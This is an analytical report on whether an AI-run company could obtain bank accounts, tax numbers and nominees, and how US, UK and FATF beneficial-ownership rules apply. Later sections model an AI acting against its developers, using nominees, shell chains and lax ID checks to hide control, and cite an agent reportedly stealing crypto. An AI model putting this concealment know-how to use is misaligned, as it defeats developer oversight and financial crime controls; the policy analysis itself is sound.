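Delaware's draft would not let an AIC be a bank, so an AIC would have to find a bank willing to take it as a customer. Attic Storage LLC also needs a willing bank, because its landlord, staff and most of its suppliers will want ordinary money. A bank cannot hold that money for a company until it knows which humans it is dealing with.

### What a bank has to establish

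When a company applies for an account, the bank checks that the company exists and finds out who is acting for it and which humans are behind it. In the United States, these duties come from rules under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law against money laundering. The bank collects Attic's name, address and tax number and confirms that Attic exists, usually from its formation documents. Whoever opens the account then tells the bank who owns and runs Attic.

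The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) set the requirements for that last step in its 2016 Customer Due Diligence Rule, which contains two tests. Under the ownership test, the bank identifies every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or through other companies. Under the control test, it identifies one individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing the company, such as its chief executive. A company with five equal owners has nobody to report under the ownership test, but like every other company it must name someone under the control test.

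A memberless Attic could pass the ownership test, because the rule accepts that a company may have no large owner. The control test is the obstacle, because it requires the company to name an individual who directs it. After Ana leaves, no individual does, and the rule doesn't let the company name a program instead. Attic East and Attic West, which own each other, would have the same problem. A bank that traced the ownership of either company would find only the other, and would still need the name of a human in charge.

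Attic could hire Ben as its manager and name him to the bank. If he had real discretion, the answer would be true, but then a human would be running the company. If the operating agreement obliged him to do whatever the program ordered, he would have the title without the responsibility. The bank might well accept him anyway, because it has to verify only his identity. It can generally take the company's word that he runs it, unless it knows of a reason to doubt that. An AI-run company that answered honestly would therefore have more trouble opening an account than one that lied. Professional nominees also rely on banks not having to verify who runs a company.

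British banks have similar duties under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. They must identify anyone who owns or controls more than 25 percent of the company, and verify the identity and authority of any person who claims to act for it. An AI agent has no identity document, so a human would have to deal with the bank at least once. If the bank has tried everything and still cannot find a beneficial owner, it may treat the senior person managing the company as one. EU countries have comparable national rules, which a single EU regulation will largely replace in July 2027.

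### What changed in 2026

American banks used to have to identify a company's owners again whenever the company opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement on February 13, 2026, calling it burdensome and duplicative. The order applies to certain banks, mutual funds, brokers and dealers, according to DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026). These institutions must still identify the owners when a company first opens an account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and whenever their own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026).

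The order might make Attic's first account easier to keep, though not easier to get. Suppose Ana opens the account in March as the company's sole member and withdraws from the company in June. In September the program applies to the same bank for a second account. Under the old rule, the bank would have had to check again who owned the company, and the program would have had to lie or admit that Ana had left. Now the bank can rely on what she told it in March, as long as nothing has made it suspicious.

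Banks also have to monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions. A storage company that receives small monthly payments and rents servers would look ordinary, but the bank would have more reason for suspicion if it called Ana about a large transfer and she said she had left. Account contracts usually let a bank close an account without going to court, so Attic could lose its account long before any judge decided whether a memberless LLC was valid.

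### The person behind the tax number

The tax number a bank asks for is normally an Employer Identification Number (EIN), issued by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A company also needs one to run a payroll. An EIN proves very little about a company, because the IRS uses it to keep track of taxpayers and does not certify that the business is sound or lawfully managed.

The application, Form SS-4, requires the applicant to name a "responsible party". Unless the applicant is a government body, this must be an individual who has their own taxpayer number and enough control over the company to direct what happens to its money. Software therefore cannot be the responsible party, though it can fill in the form. Someone who merely lends a name while the company is being formed does not qualify either. Whoever signs the form does so under penalty of perjury.

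A company must tell the IRS within sixty days if its responsible party changes. When Ana left, Attic would have to report the change but would have no human to name in her place. Its employer identification number would not expire, and a supplier or bank could not tell from the number that she had left. Like the bank, the IRS is strict about whom a company names at the start but relies on the company to report later changes.

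### Manfred

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, an American project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that an agent named Manfred had formed its own company. ClawBank claimed that no agent had done this autonomously before, according to Nijkerk (2026) in *The Protocol*, a CoinDesk newsletter. Its developer, Justice Conder, called it the first such case "to the company's knowledge". *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (da Costa) also quotes a post from Manfred's account on X: "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." ClawBank also said that Manfred had applied to the IRS for an EIN and held a crypto wallet and a federally insured bank account, according to *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026).

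The evidence for all this is ClawBank's own account. The fullest retelling is *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), from BlockEden.xyz, a firm that sells infrastructure to blockchain developers. Neither it nor da Costa names the bank or the state that registered the company. Knowing the state would let anyone look up the formation documents, which are public. Conder called the company a corporation, while BlockEden.xyz describes a single-member LLC. A Delaware corporation would need a human director and an LLC would need a member, so under either description the accounts leave out a person.

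BlockEden.xyz writes that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers into the IRS website. But it also acknowledges that either the tax form named Conder or another human as the responsible party, in which case Manfred was not the controller on record, or the form was inaccurate. The bank account raises the same problem, because the bank needed identity details that Manfred does not have. These doubts deserve more weight than the article's favorable claims, since the firm has an interest in agents becoming customers.

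| Step | What ClawBank claims | The human the step ordinarily requires | Who it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the company | Manfred did it autonomously | A member for an LLC, or a director for a Delaware corporation | Not stated |
| Getting the EIN | Manfred filed the form | An individual as responsible party | Not stated |
| Opening the bank account | Manfred holds the account | An individual who controls the company, and any large owners | Not stated |
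| Setting up the wallet | Manfred holds the wallet | None, if the program keeps its own keys | Not applicable |

Manfred most likely filled in the tax form and the bank application with a human's details. ClawBank's statement that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required" is consistent with that. Getting through several official systems without help would still be an achievement for an agent, but Manfred would have been doing clerical work for a company that someone else owns. The deposit insurance doesn't support the claim, because it protects customers if a bank fails and does not involve the insurer approving any of them.

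In July 2026 ClawBank said that two incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Conder insisted that this was not a scripted demonstration. He told Unchained in *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* that he "gave them one goal", to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, so the agents chose the deal after a human had decided they should make one.

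### What Meow's service does

Meow, a San Francisco startup, has published much more about the human's role. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* reports that Meow launched banking for AI agents on April 8, 2026, and said an agent could apply for an account and complete the identity checks from a single prompt. Meow added company formation on May 28. It is not a bank, and its partner, Grasshopper Bank, holds customers' deposits.

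In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, written for Meow's own blog, Crawford (2026) describes setting up a company. Anthropic's Claude asked him for the type of entity, the state, the name and the beneficial owner. Crawford then used his phone to send his Social Security number, driver's license and a selfie to a separate verification service. Claude received only a token confirming that he had passed. It filed the formation papers, applied for the EIN and submitted the bank application, which the partner bank reviewed before releasing an account number. Crawford calls the identity check "the only human-touch step", though he also answered questions about where the money came from and chose the customer for the first invoice.

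So the agent completes the identity check by sending a human to take it. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* names two steps that "stay human by design", the identity check and the decision about what the agent may do with the money. Meow's chief executive writes in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that by default an agent cannot move money on its own. The account holder has to turn on each kind of transfer and set limits, and can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

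A company with no owner would fit badly into this system. If one LLC owns another, the bank traces the ownership up to natural persons, according to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*. Crawford adds that unusual ownership can lead to a more thorough review by the partner bank. These are Meow's descriptions of its own controls, and they do not show how often the controls fail. They do show that Meow has kept a human in the process despite strong commercial reasons to remove one.

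Meow nevertheless encourages customers to form many companies. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, recommends a separate LLC for each agent, so that a lawsuit or a hacked agent puts only one company's money at risk. He estimates that forming one takes about fifteen minutes. This resembles the future LoPucki feared, in which every copy of a program has its own company, except that the operator's holding company owns 100 percent of each LLC and collects the revenue. An investigator who found one of the LLCs could therefore trace it to the operator and then find the others.

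### Other accounts for agents

Products from other firms follow the same pattern, even when the marketing suggests otherwise. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, from the investment fund Archetype, states that the agent is not the legal account holder. Ant International's account for agents lets them move a business's money under permissions set in advance, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Anchorage Digital, a federally chartered crypto bank, checks which agent is acting, on whose authority and with what spending limit. Its chief executive expects agents to become "first-class" economic actors, but for now companies fund and control them, according to iProUP's *CEO de Anchorage anticipa que los agentes de IA necesitarán sus propias* (2026).

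Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that JPMorgan restricts outside agents' access to its customers' personal accounts, while some smaller banks permit it. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders warned at a conference in June that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. The weak point may therefore be the monitoring of accounts after they are opened. If a bank expects a customer's agent to log in and make payments, it will find it harder to notice that the customer has stopped supervising the agent or is no longer there.

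### Cryptocurrency wallets

A program can avoid banks by holding cryptocurrency under its own keys, as in Bayern's original example. Coinbase, a large American exchange, has released a tool that lets agents hold funds and send payments independently, according to The Block, as quoted in White's *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*. But another Coinbase product, SiliconANGLE reports, works inside a human customer's account and lets the customer decide how much freedom the agent gets, so an agent that trades through it is using someone else's money with permission.

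Bank of Bots, an American startup, announced what it called the first loan to an AI agent. The agent signed the loan agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money in a wallet outside any bank's custody. But its human operator had already passed an identity check, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*. The lender presumably wanted a person it could pursue if the agent did not repay.

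How easily a wallet can be frozen depends on what it holds. Nobody can block a bitcoin payment centrally, although an exchange can freeze bitcoins that reach it, and a court can order whoever has the keys to hand them over. The Bank of Bots loan was in USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a token that a company issues and promises to redeem for dollars. The issuer of USDC can block any address, so it could freeze the agent's money without having the keys to the agent's wallet. Programs that need a stable price for renting servers would tend to use stablecoins, and would lose most of the protection that keys provide.

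A landlord might accept a year's rent in cryptocurrency, but the tenancy would still have to be in a person's name, and that person could sublet the premises or move in. Staff would also need a person as their employer. Even an online business consists largely of things a wallet does not control. *From wallet to company*, an article by another vendor, EigenCloud, lists code repositories, cloud services, user databases and login credentials. If the provider closed the storage program's server account, the program could have no right to get its customers' files back, even if it held a million dollars in bitcoin.

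### A human who holds the account

The alternative is for a person to open an account and let the program use it. They could do this knowingly, for pay or out of conviction, or in the belief that they were working for an ordinary remote employer. The bank has verified a real person, and that person can rent an office or hire a technician like anyone else.

But everything would be in Ben's name, so the bank would treat the money as his, and he could withdraw it all at any time. His creditors could claim it, and his heirs would inherit it. The program could not sue him. If Ben had been deceived, he would probably stop as soon as he found out, and might call the police. If he had known the truth all along, he would be risking a closed account and possibly prosecution, since moving money for an undisclosed party can be money laundering.

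A company would improve the program's position here. If Ben held the money on behalf of Attic and then kept it, Attic could sue him. Attic could also replace him without renegotiating its lease or contracts. But it would need a lawyer to act for it and explain to a court why an LLC with no members should get its money back.

| Arrangement | Who owns the money in law | Who can stop payments | Main limitation |
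|---|---|---|---|
| Company bank account | The company | The bank, a court, or the human who set the permissions | Needs a named human |
| Wallet with the program's own keys | Usually whoever uses the program | A stablecoin's issuer, or an exchange that receives the coins | Cannot lease, employ or sue |
| Agent tool inside a customer's account | The customer | The customer, the platform or a court | Ends when the customer withdraws permission |
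| Human's bank account | The human, as far as the bank is concerned | The human, the bank or a court | Program has no claim against the human |

### What a company adds for an AI acting against its developers

An AI acting against its developers would want money mainly to buy computing power and people's help. Researchers already test whether models can earn money and obtain accounts without assistance, but their results quickly go out of date as models improve. For small sums, a company would be more trouble than it was worth, and an agent that steals would not need one. In October 2026, Fortune reported that an OpenAI agent had stolen from a crypto wallet to fund a task.

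A company becomes more useful as the sums grow. With 5,000 customers, the storage program spends $35,000 a month on server space. At that scale, a provider is likely to want an invoice address, a contract and a customer it can sue. Regular payments also attract less attention from a business account than from a stranger's wallet. A company could also lease a building for its own computers, and would remain the tenant after the first human helper left.

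The same company would make the AI easier to stop once its developers became suspicious. The developers could find the company's registered agent, ask a court to freeze the account, and demand the bank's records, which would name at least one human. They could also claim the money as their program's earnings, and they would keep that claim even if the AI moved the money into a company. An AI that kept its money in bitcoins and its copies on scattered servers would have less to spend, but a court would have fewer people to summon.

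A company therefore matters most to an AI that nobody has noticed yet, or that has a loyal human to help it. With a company, the AI can spend more, for longer, on things it could not buy with a wallet. It still depends on humans, because the bank and the IRS each require a named individual, and an AI with a willing individual could already have used that person's own account. Bayern's objection to LoPucki, that one cooperative human would do instead of an ownerless company, is stronger for banking than for company law, because some states' statutes may allow a company with no human in it, while an honest application for a bank account must name one.

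## How nominee directors and layers of shell companies hide who is in control

A human who lends their name to an AI-run company's bank application does not have to run the company or even know what it does. People have long hired others to appear on company papers in their place. An AI could use the same services, so how well these services have hidden human owners gives some idea of how well they would hide an AI.

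### What nominees do

A nominee shareholder votes as the real owner instructs and passes on any dividends. A nominee director signs the company's contracts, accounts and bank forms but leaves the decisions to someone else. If Ana wanted to stay out of Corner Vending's records altogether, Ben could hold her interest and her friend Carla could be manager in name only. Someone who obtained the records would find the names of two real people who don't make the company's decisions.

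People use nominees for ordinary reasons. Stockbrokers hold clients' shares through nominees so they can trade them quickly. A foreign business may need a director who lives in the country, and a developer buying up a street house by house may not want the last sellers to know who is buying. Lawyers also use "nominee director" to mean someone a large investor openly appoints to the board to look after its interests.

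The same arrangements help people who have something to hide. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) examined 106 cases and found nominees in a large majority of them. FATF wrote it with the Egmont Group, the international network of agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Many of the nominees were "straw men", meaning spouses, children or business associates rather than professionals. Some people used nominees to keep running companies after a court had banned them from being directors. FATF and the Egmont Group accept that nominees are lawful in most countries but question whether the practice's benefits still justify the risk.

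Company law generally gives nominee directors the same duties as other directors, even if they only sign documents. The UK's Companies Act 2006, for example, requires every director, including a nominee, to act in the way they honestly think will promote the company's success, take reasonable care and exercise independent judgment. A private promise to obey someone else does not excuse a breach. The Act also extends duties to a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. A program is not a person, so the rule presumably would not cover it, but it might cover a human who operated the program.

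Delaware is more lenient with LLCs. An operating agreement there can remove a manager's duties of loyalty and care, but not the basic obligation of good faith implied in every contract. A manager who had agreed to follow a program could therefore do so without breaching those duties, whereas a British director who did the same would have to be able to defend each decision as their own.

A director's duties may matter little if nobody enforces them. In December 2009 Thai special forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. The plane had been hired by SP Trading, a New Zealand company whose only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who worked at a Burger King in Auckland. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that a firm that set up companies for others had hired her to sign documents for $15 each. She was the director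 of scores of companies and apparently knew nothing of the arms deal until officials contacted her. A New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address and soon released her. When the book appeared, nobody had identified the people who arranged the shipment.

### A chain of three companies

An owner can combine a nominee with layering, in which one company owns another, often across a border. Suppose people in Ohio lose money to Alder Ltd, a company registered in country A. Alder's only shareholder is Birch Ltd, in country B, and Birch's only shareholder is Cedar Ltd, in country C. Cedar's shares are in the name of Dan, a nominee who lives in country C.

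An Ohio prosecutor cannot order a company agent in country A to hand over records. The US government has to request them from country A's government, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which countries collect evidence for one another. The reply names Birch. Country A cannot order an agent in country B to hand over records either, so the prosecutor needs a new request to country B, and that reply names Cedar. The reply to a third request, to country C, names Dan. The prosecutor has to make the requests one at a time because each reply reveals where the next request has to go.

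If each of the three requests took eight months, reaching Dan would take two years, and whoever controlled Cedar could use that time to empty Alder. A government may also refuse to help, or find that the agent never collected the information. If each request had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of reaching Dan would be about 51 percent (0.8³).

Investigators do not always have to trace ownership through every company in the chain. Alder's bank should have identified the human owner when it opened the account, and information from banks was invaluable in many of the cases that FATF and Egmont Group studied. Police and financial agencies also help one another informally. The chain hides the owner best if the bank accepted a nominee's name at the start, because the bank's records, the quickest source, then identify the wrong person.

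Criminals usually combine a chain of companies with some direct control and the help of professionals or straw men, as the owners did in most of the 106 cases. When a scheme involved several firms that sell company services, those firms were nearly always in different countries. In a similar, well-known case, the British arms firm BAE Systems pleaded guilty in the United States in 2010 over secret payments to Saudi officials. According to Findley and colleagues, the payments went through a series of middlemen and through shell companies in Britain and the British Virgin Islands.

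### Testing the firms that sell companies

Court cases show that anonymous companies exist, but not how hard they are to get. To measure the difficulty, Findley and colleagues posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed firms that form companies for clients. They made 7,466 approaches to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, most of them in 2010 and 2011. Each consultant claimed to want a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep business confidential, and in nearly every version of the email asked which identity documents the firm would need.

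The researchers randomly varied the wording of the emails so that they could attribute any difference in the replies to it. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In other versions, he either came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had links to a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. In another, he offered extra money for confidentiality.

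Two people independently classified each reply. They counted a firm as compliant with the international standard if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if it asked for something weaker. In 48 percent of replies, the firm fell short of the standard, and in 22 percent it asked for no identification. One firm had told the researchers in an earlier exercise that it could not give away any information because it collected none.

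These percentages exclude the firms that never replied, although the table includes them. The table covers the international sample, which had only a few American firms.

| Customer | No reply | Asked for certified ID | Offered a company with no ID | Average approaches per anonymous offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk baseline | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 11.3 |
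| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 18.5 |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 16.6 |

A customer who looked corrupt could get an anonymous company about as easily as one who looked harmless. Among the firms that replied, about a third asked for certified ID in both cases. Findley and colleagues stress that firms asked the corrupt-looking customer for it less often overall, but this is mostly because fewer of them replied. Offering extra money had a clearer effect, lowering the share of replies that demanded certified ID from 34 to 28 percent. Firms were more careful with customers who looked linked to terrorism, but such a customer would still have succeeded after about nineteen emails.

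When firms did not reply, it usually had little to do with suspicion of the customer. The researchers emailed the firms that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business, and about nine in ten ignored that email too.

Anonymous shell companies were hardest to buy from firms in tax havens. A customer would have had to approach about 25 of these firms to be offered one, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data on 1,639 firms from the same project and also found firms in rich countries less compliant. Poorer countries enforced the rules better, so cost is unlikely to explain the weaker compliance in rich countries. Governments had spent years pressing tax havens to reform but had put less pressure on themselves.

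The researchers stopped at the offer stage and bought no companies, partly because signing documents in a false name would have been a crime. Some firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale, so the figures measure how many firms were willing to start without one.

### Later tests of firms and banks

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. The share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The list of firms was different the second time, so the small rise in anonymous offers may not reflect a real change. But there is no sign of the large fall that a decade of new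 laws on company ownership should have produced.

Findley and colleagues also scored countries on their laws against illicit finance and compared the scores with how firms behaved in the first round. Countries with stricter laws tended to have more careful firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation. The United States was the clearest case of firms doing much worse than expected from the country's laws.

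Public attention may do more than a change in the law to make firms wary of providing anonymous companies to people under sanctions. For *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (2022), Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached firms using the names of six sanctioned Russian officials, changing only the middle initials. An internet search for any of the names quickly revealed the sanctions. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, these customers did about as well as ordinary ones. According to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023), a sanctioned official needed an average of 14 emails to get an anonymous company in 2020 and twice as many by mid-2022, although the relevant law had not changed. Firms in countries without such sanctions also grew more cautious.

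In this study, the researchers did not count a firm as compliant if it asked only for a nominee director's passport, because the real owner would remain unknown. Banks often make the same omission. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed a dozen real shell companies, some in places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion and others in places with a good reputation, and asked the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), which describes an early version of the results, reports that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not say that it had to be the owner's, so a nominee's passport would apparently have satisfied those banks.

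Banks treated risky and safe companies much the same. They also responded similarly whether a company claimed revenue of $500,000 or $30 million, which is hard to explain if they were knowingly taking risks for profit. Findley and colleagues think banks may follow routines instead. The abstract published with the study's dataset describes banks as somewhat more sensitive to risk, calling them "moderately responsive to risk", but with small effects. As with the firms, these were first replies to emails, and a bank could still have turned a company down after seeing its documents.

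### When the hidden controller is software

None of these experiments had an AI as the customer, so applying their results to one is an inference. But the consultants in *Global Shell Games* existed only as names and email accounts, and said they travelled too much to be reached any other way. A current AI system could write those emails, answer the firms' questions and pay the yearly fees, and needing ten or twenty attempts would hardly slow it down.

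An AI would have no passport to send, so it would have to find a firm that did not ask for one or a human willing to supply theirs. After forming the company, the AI would still need people to sign where the law requires a human director, to satisfy the bank and to appear in court. One American provider, replying to the customer who looked like a terrorist financier, wrote that "you'd need someone here to put their name on it" and open bank accounts, and would not consider doing so for less than $5,000 a month. Lu Zhang charged $15 a document, and the difference in price presumably reflects what each of them suspected.

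Human owners often choose nominees they trust, such as a wife or a cousin. Unless someone sympathized with it, an AI would have to rely on strangers, who could talk to investigators, report the company unprompted or take its money.

A nominee like Lu Zhang could tell investigators little about who was in charge, but she could name the firm that hired her. That firm would have emails and payment records, which might eventually lead to a suspect if the client were human. If the client were an AI, the records might lead to an email account, a cryptocurrency wallet and a rented server, and investigators could spend months looking for a criminal who did not exist. The server would be the most useful lead, because examining it could reveal the program and perhaps who had developed it.

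However, a court can often stop a company without knowing who controls it. It could freeze Alder's account and order Dan to hand over Cedar's shares, and a nominee who knew nothing would have little reason to resist. The arms dealers behind SP Trading lost their cargo but stayed free, which probably mattered more to them. An AI would gain less by staying unidentified. Its developers could not shut it down if they had not connected it to the company, but it would still lose whatever the company owned.

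Few nominees and professionals seem to report their clients. FATF and Egmont Group judged about half of the intermediaries in their cases to be complicit, which leaves many who were deceived or careless, yet only four had reported their suspicions. These figures can't be treated as general rates because authorities supplied the cases, which excludes schemes that nobody discovered and perhaps schemes that an early report prevented. But they show that Lu Zhang was not unusual in serving people she knew nothing about.

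The more nominees an AI uses, the more likely it is that at least one will go to the police. If each nominee independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, an AI with one nominee would probably not be reported that year, while an AI with twenty would have a 64 percent chance of being reported (1 − 0.95²⁰). Using the same person for every company would avoid this added risk, but that person's name would link the companies to one another.

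The nominee's power over the money is a more serious problem for an AI than for a human owner. If Dan held Cedar's shares for Ana and sold them, she could sue him, although she would have to reveal that she owned them. If he held the shares for an AI, it could not sue him.

But Dan may never learn that he is working for a program. If he assumes his client is a rich and possibly dangerous human, he has good reason to leave the money alone. His ignorance would then protect the program's assets as well as its identity, at least until he learned the truth from an investigator or from a mistake by the program.

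## What international rules on beneficial ownership require, and how they treat an AI controller

Under the international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), governments should be able to find a company's beneficial owner, who is never a nominee. Dan is a nominee, so his name should not be enough for anyone who asks who is behind Cedar Ltd. But FATF assumes in these standards that every company has a human behind it.

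### How FATF's standards become law

FATF (2012) sets out its standards in 40 Recommendations, last amended in June 2026, with most of the detail in the interpretive notes and glossary. Each government has to write the standards into its own law, and can adapt them to its legal system, because they do not bind companies or banks directly. The American and British rules on company bank accounts are national versions of these standards. FATF lets countries choose the size of stake, up to 25 percent, that makes someone a reportable owner, and both countries use the maximum.

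FATF influences governments through evaluations and public lists, because it cannot fine those that ignore it. Evaluators from other countries examine a government's laws and how well they work. In the current round, each country then gets a list of priority reforms to complete within three years (FATF, 2026). FATF can also put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which means they have agreed to an action plan with deadlines, or on its "black list". As of October 30, 2026, the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF was calling for countermeasures against the first two (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026).

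FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire from its grey list in October 2026, after two years. The reforms that got the country off the list included giving officials better access to information on company ownership. Foreign banks may examine a listed country's transactions more closely, which makes payments slower and more expensive, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Grey-listing does not oblige banks to apply extra checks to every customer from the country, so the delay and expense depend on how cautious the banks are.

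The United States is less vulnerable to this kind of pressure because few foreign banks could do without the dollar. FATF's evaluation, published on December 1, 2026, placed the country in enhanced follow-up, a closer form of monitoring separate from the grey list. One reason was that American companies do not have to report their owners to the federal government, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

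More than 200 jurisdictions belong to FATF's global network, so amending its standards would be the most direct way to get the near-universal rule that LoPucki thinks necessary. Governments would still have to apply it, and the American example suggests that some would be slow.

### Recommendation 24: companies

FATF's Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons. An earlier version, reproduced in *Recommendation 24* by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, required "adequate, accurate and timely" information on who owned and controlled them. It let countries decide how to collect this information and how to prevent the misuse of nominees. In March 2022, FATF replaced "timely" with "up-to-date" and was more specific about what all three terms meant.

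Information is adequate if it identifies the humans who own or control a company and explains how they do so. For Attic Storage LLC, while Ana is its member, this would include her full name, date of birth and address, and the fact that she owns the whole company. The information is accurate if someone has verified both her identity and her status as owner against reliable, independent sources. It is up-to-date if Attic reports any change within a reasonable period, for which FATF gives one month as an example. Ana's identity is much easier to verify than her status, because a passport can prove who she is but not that she controls Attic.

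FATF wants this information to come from several sources. Attic must know who its beneficial owners are and tell the authorities when they ask. A public body must also hold the information, usually in an ownership register, unless the country has another mechanism that gives officials equally efficient access. Where these two are not enough, countries must add other sources, such as the records of banks and stock exchanges. Transparency International (2021) supported this combination when FATF consulted on it.

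FATF's *5th Round Methodology Revisions to R.24/R.25 and IO.5 on Beneficial Ownership* (2023), a secretariat draft for evaluators, proposed that countries could use banks' customer records to supplement a register of beneficial owners but not to replace one. This would matter for an AI-run company that avoided banks and kept its money in cryptocurrency, because no bank would have a file on it.

The 2022 revision also bans new bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically has the certificate. Countries must convert existing ones into registered shares or have a regulated institution hold them (FATF, 2022). The glossary's definition of bearer shares also covers similar instruments whose owners can't be traced. That would presumably include a digital token that made whoever had its cryptographic key a member of Attic, if nobody could trace the key to a person.

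Countries can require nominees to disclose their status, license them, or prohibit them. Under disclosure, a nominee must tell both the company and the registry that they are a nominee and for whom they act. Under licensing, the authorities must still have this information, and the nominee must also keep a record of the human for whom they ultimately act. Dan would therefore have to name Cedar's real owner, if he knew who it was.

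Recommendation 24 also says a country should be able to find out who owns a foreign company that poses a risk of money laundering and has sufficient links with the country. Each country decides what counts as a sufficient link, but FATF's examples include employing staff there, owning significant real estate and having a continuing relationship with a local bank. If Attic stayed registered in Delaware but bought a building in Germany for its computers, Germany could demand to know who owned or controlled the company. This reduces the advantage LoPucki's algorithmic entities would get from registering in a lenient jurisdiction, but only in countries where they have a visible presence.

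Governments must also have access to ownership information when they buy goods and services. A city that wants to store its files with Attic should be able to check who owns the company before signing the contract.

### Recommendation 25: trusts

In a trust, one person, the trustee, manages assets for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. A trust is usually not a legal person, so FATF covers trusts separately in Recommendation 25, which it revised in February 2023. FATF's non-binding *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024) helps countries and businesses apply the revised recommendation.

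Recommendation 25 requires trustees to identify people by their role in the trust. They must hold information on the settlor (who put the assets into the trust), the trustees themselves, the beneficiaries, any protector (a person appointed to supervise the trustee), and anyone else who has ultimate control. If one of these parties is a company, trustees must also identify its beneficial owners. Countries do not need a central register of trusts, but they should consider sources of information other than the trustee.

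Suppose Ana transferred her interest in Attic to a trust whose purpose was to keep the storage program running, and made Carla the trustee. Some jurisdictions allow trusts that have a purpose but no beneficiaries. The program could not be the trustee, because it cannot own anything. The record would correctly name Ana as settlor and Carla as trustee.

Ana's name would stay on the record even after she had given up all power over the trust, but a member who leaves an LLC no longer appears in its ownership records. An investigator looking at an abandoned AI-run company would want to know who had set it up, and Recommendation 25 would keep that name on record while Recommendation 24 would not. Countries could also ask companies for their founders' names, though after thirty years a founder might be dead or remember little about the software.

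### The three tests applied to Attic

FATF's glossary defines a company's beneficial owners as the natural persons who ultimately own or control it. "Ultimately" covers ownership through a chain of other companies and indirect forms of control. Neither another company nor a program can therefore be a beneficial owner.

FATF's Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, gives banks three tests to apply in order, and Recommendation 24 relies on the same tests for the information that countries collect. The bank first looks for any human with a controlling ownership stake. If it finds none, or doubts that the owner is really in control, it looks for a human who controls the company by other means. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* gives examples such as family ties, financing and contracts. If the bank still finds nobody, it identifies the senior managing official,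 such as the chief executive.

FATF's glossary states that naming the senior managing official is only a way for a bank to complete its checks when it cannot identify the beneficial owner. Being named does not make the official the beneficial owner. If Ana owned Attic and Ben managed it, a bank applying FATF's tests would name only Ana, while an American bank would have to record both.

As long as Ana is Attic's sole member and can rewrite its operating agreement, the ownership test correctly identifies her.

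If the operating agreement locked Ana out, a register could still truthfully name her as Attic's owner, but this would be less useful because she could not change what the program did. A bank that knew this would move on to the control test. If changing the agreement required Carla's consent, she would have some influence, but a veto over amendments would not let her run the company. In Bayern's example, where 1,000 randomly chosen members each hold 0.1 percent, the ownership test would identify nobody.

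If Ana has left and Attic has no members, the result depends on what access she kept. If she can still update the program, or has the key that signs its orders, she controls Attic by other means, and the control test should identify her even though the operating agreement doesn't name her. This makes the control test the most useful of the three for AI-run companies, since founders who claim to have given up control may well have kept access.

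The case Bayern describes, in which nobody can alter the program, is harder. The firm that rents Attic its servers could shut the program down, and so could an AI developer if the program relied on its model. But nobody would say that an electricity company controls a manufacturer because it can cut off power to the factory. Attic's registered agent only passes on letters. Attic has no manager either, so none of the three tests would identify a person.

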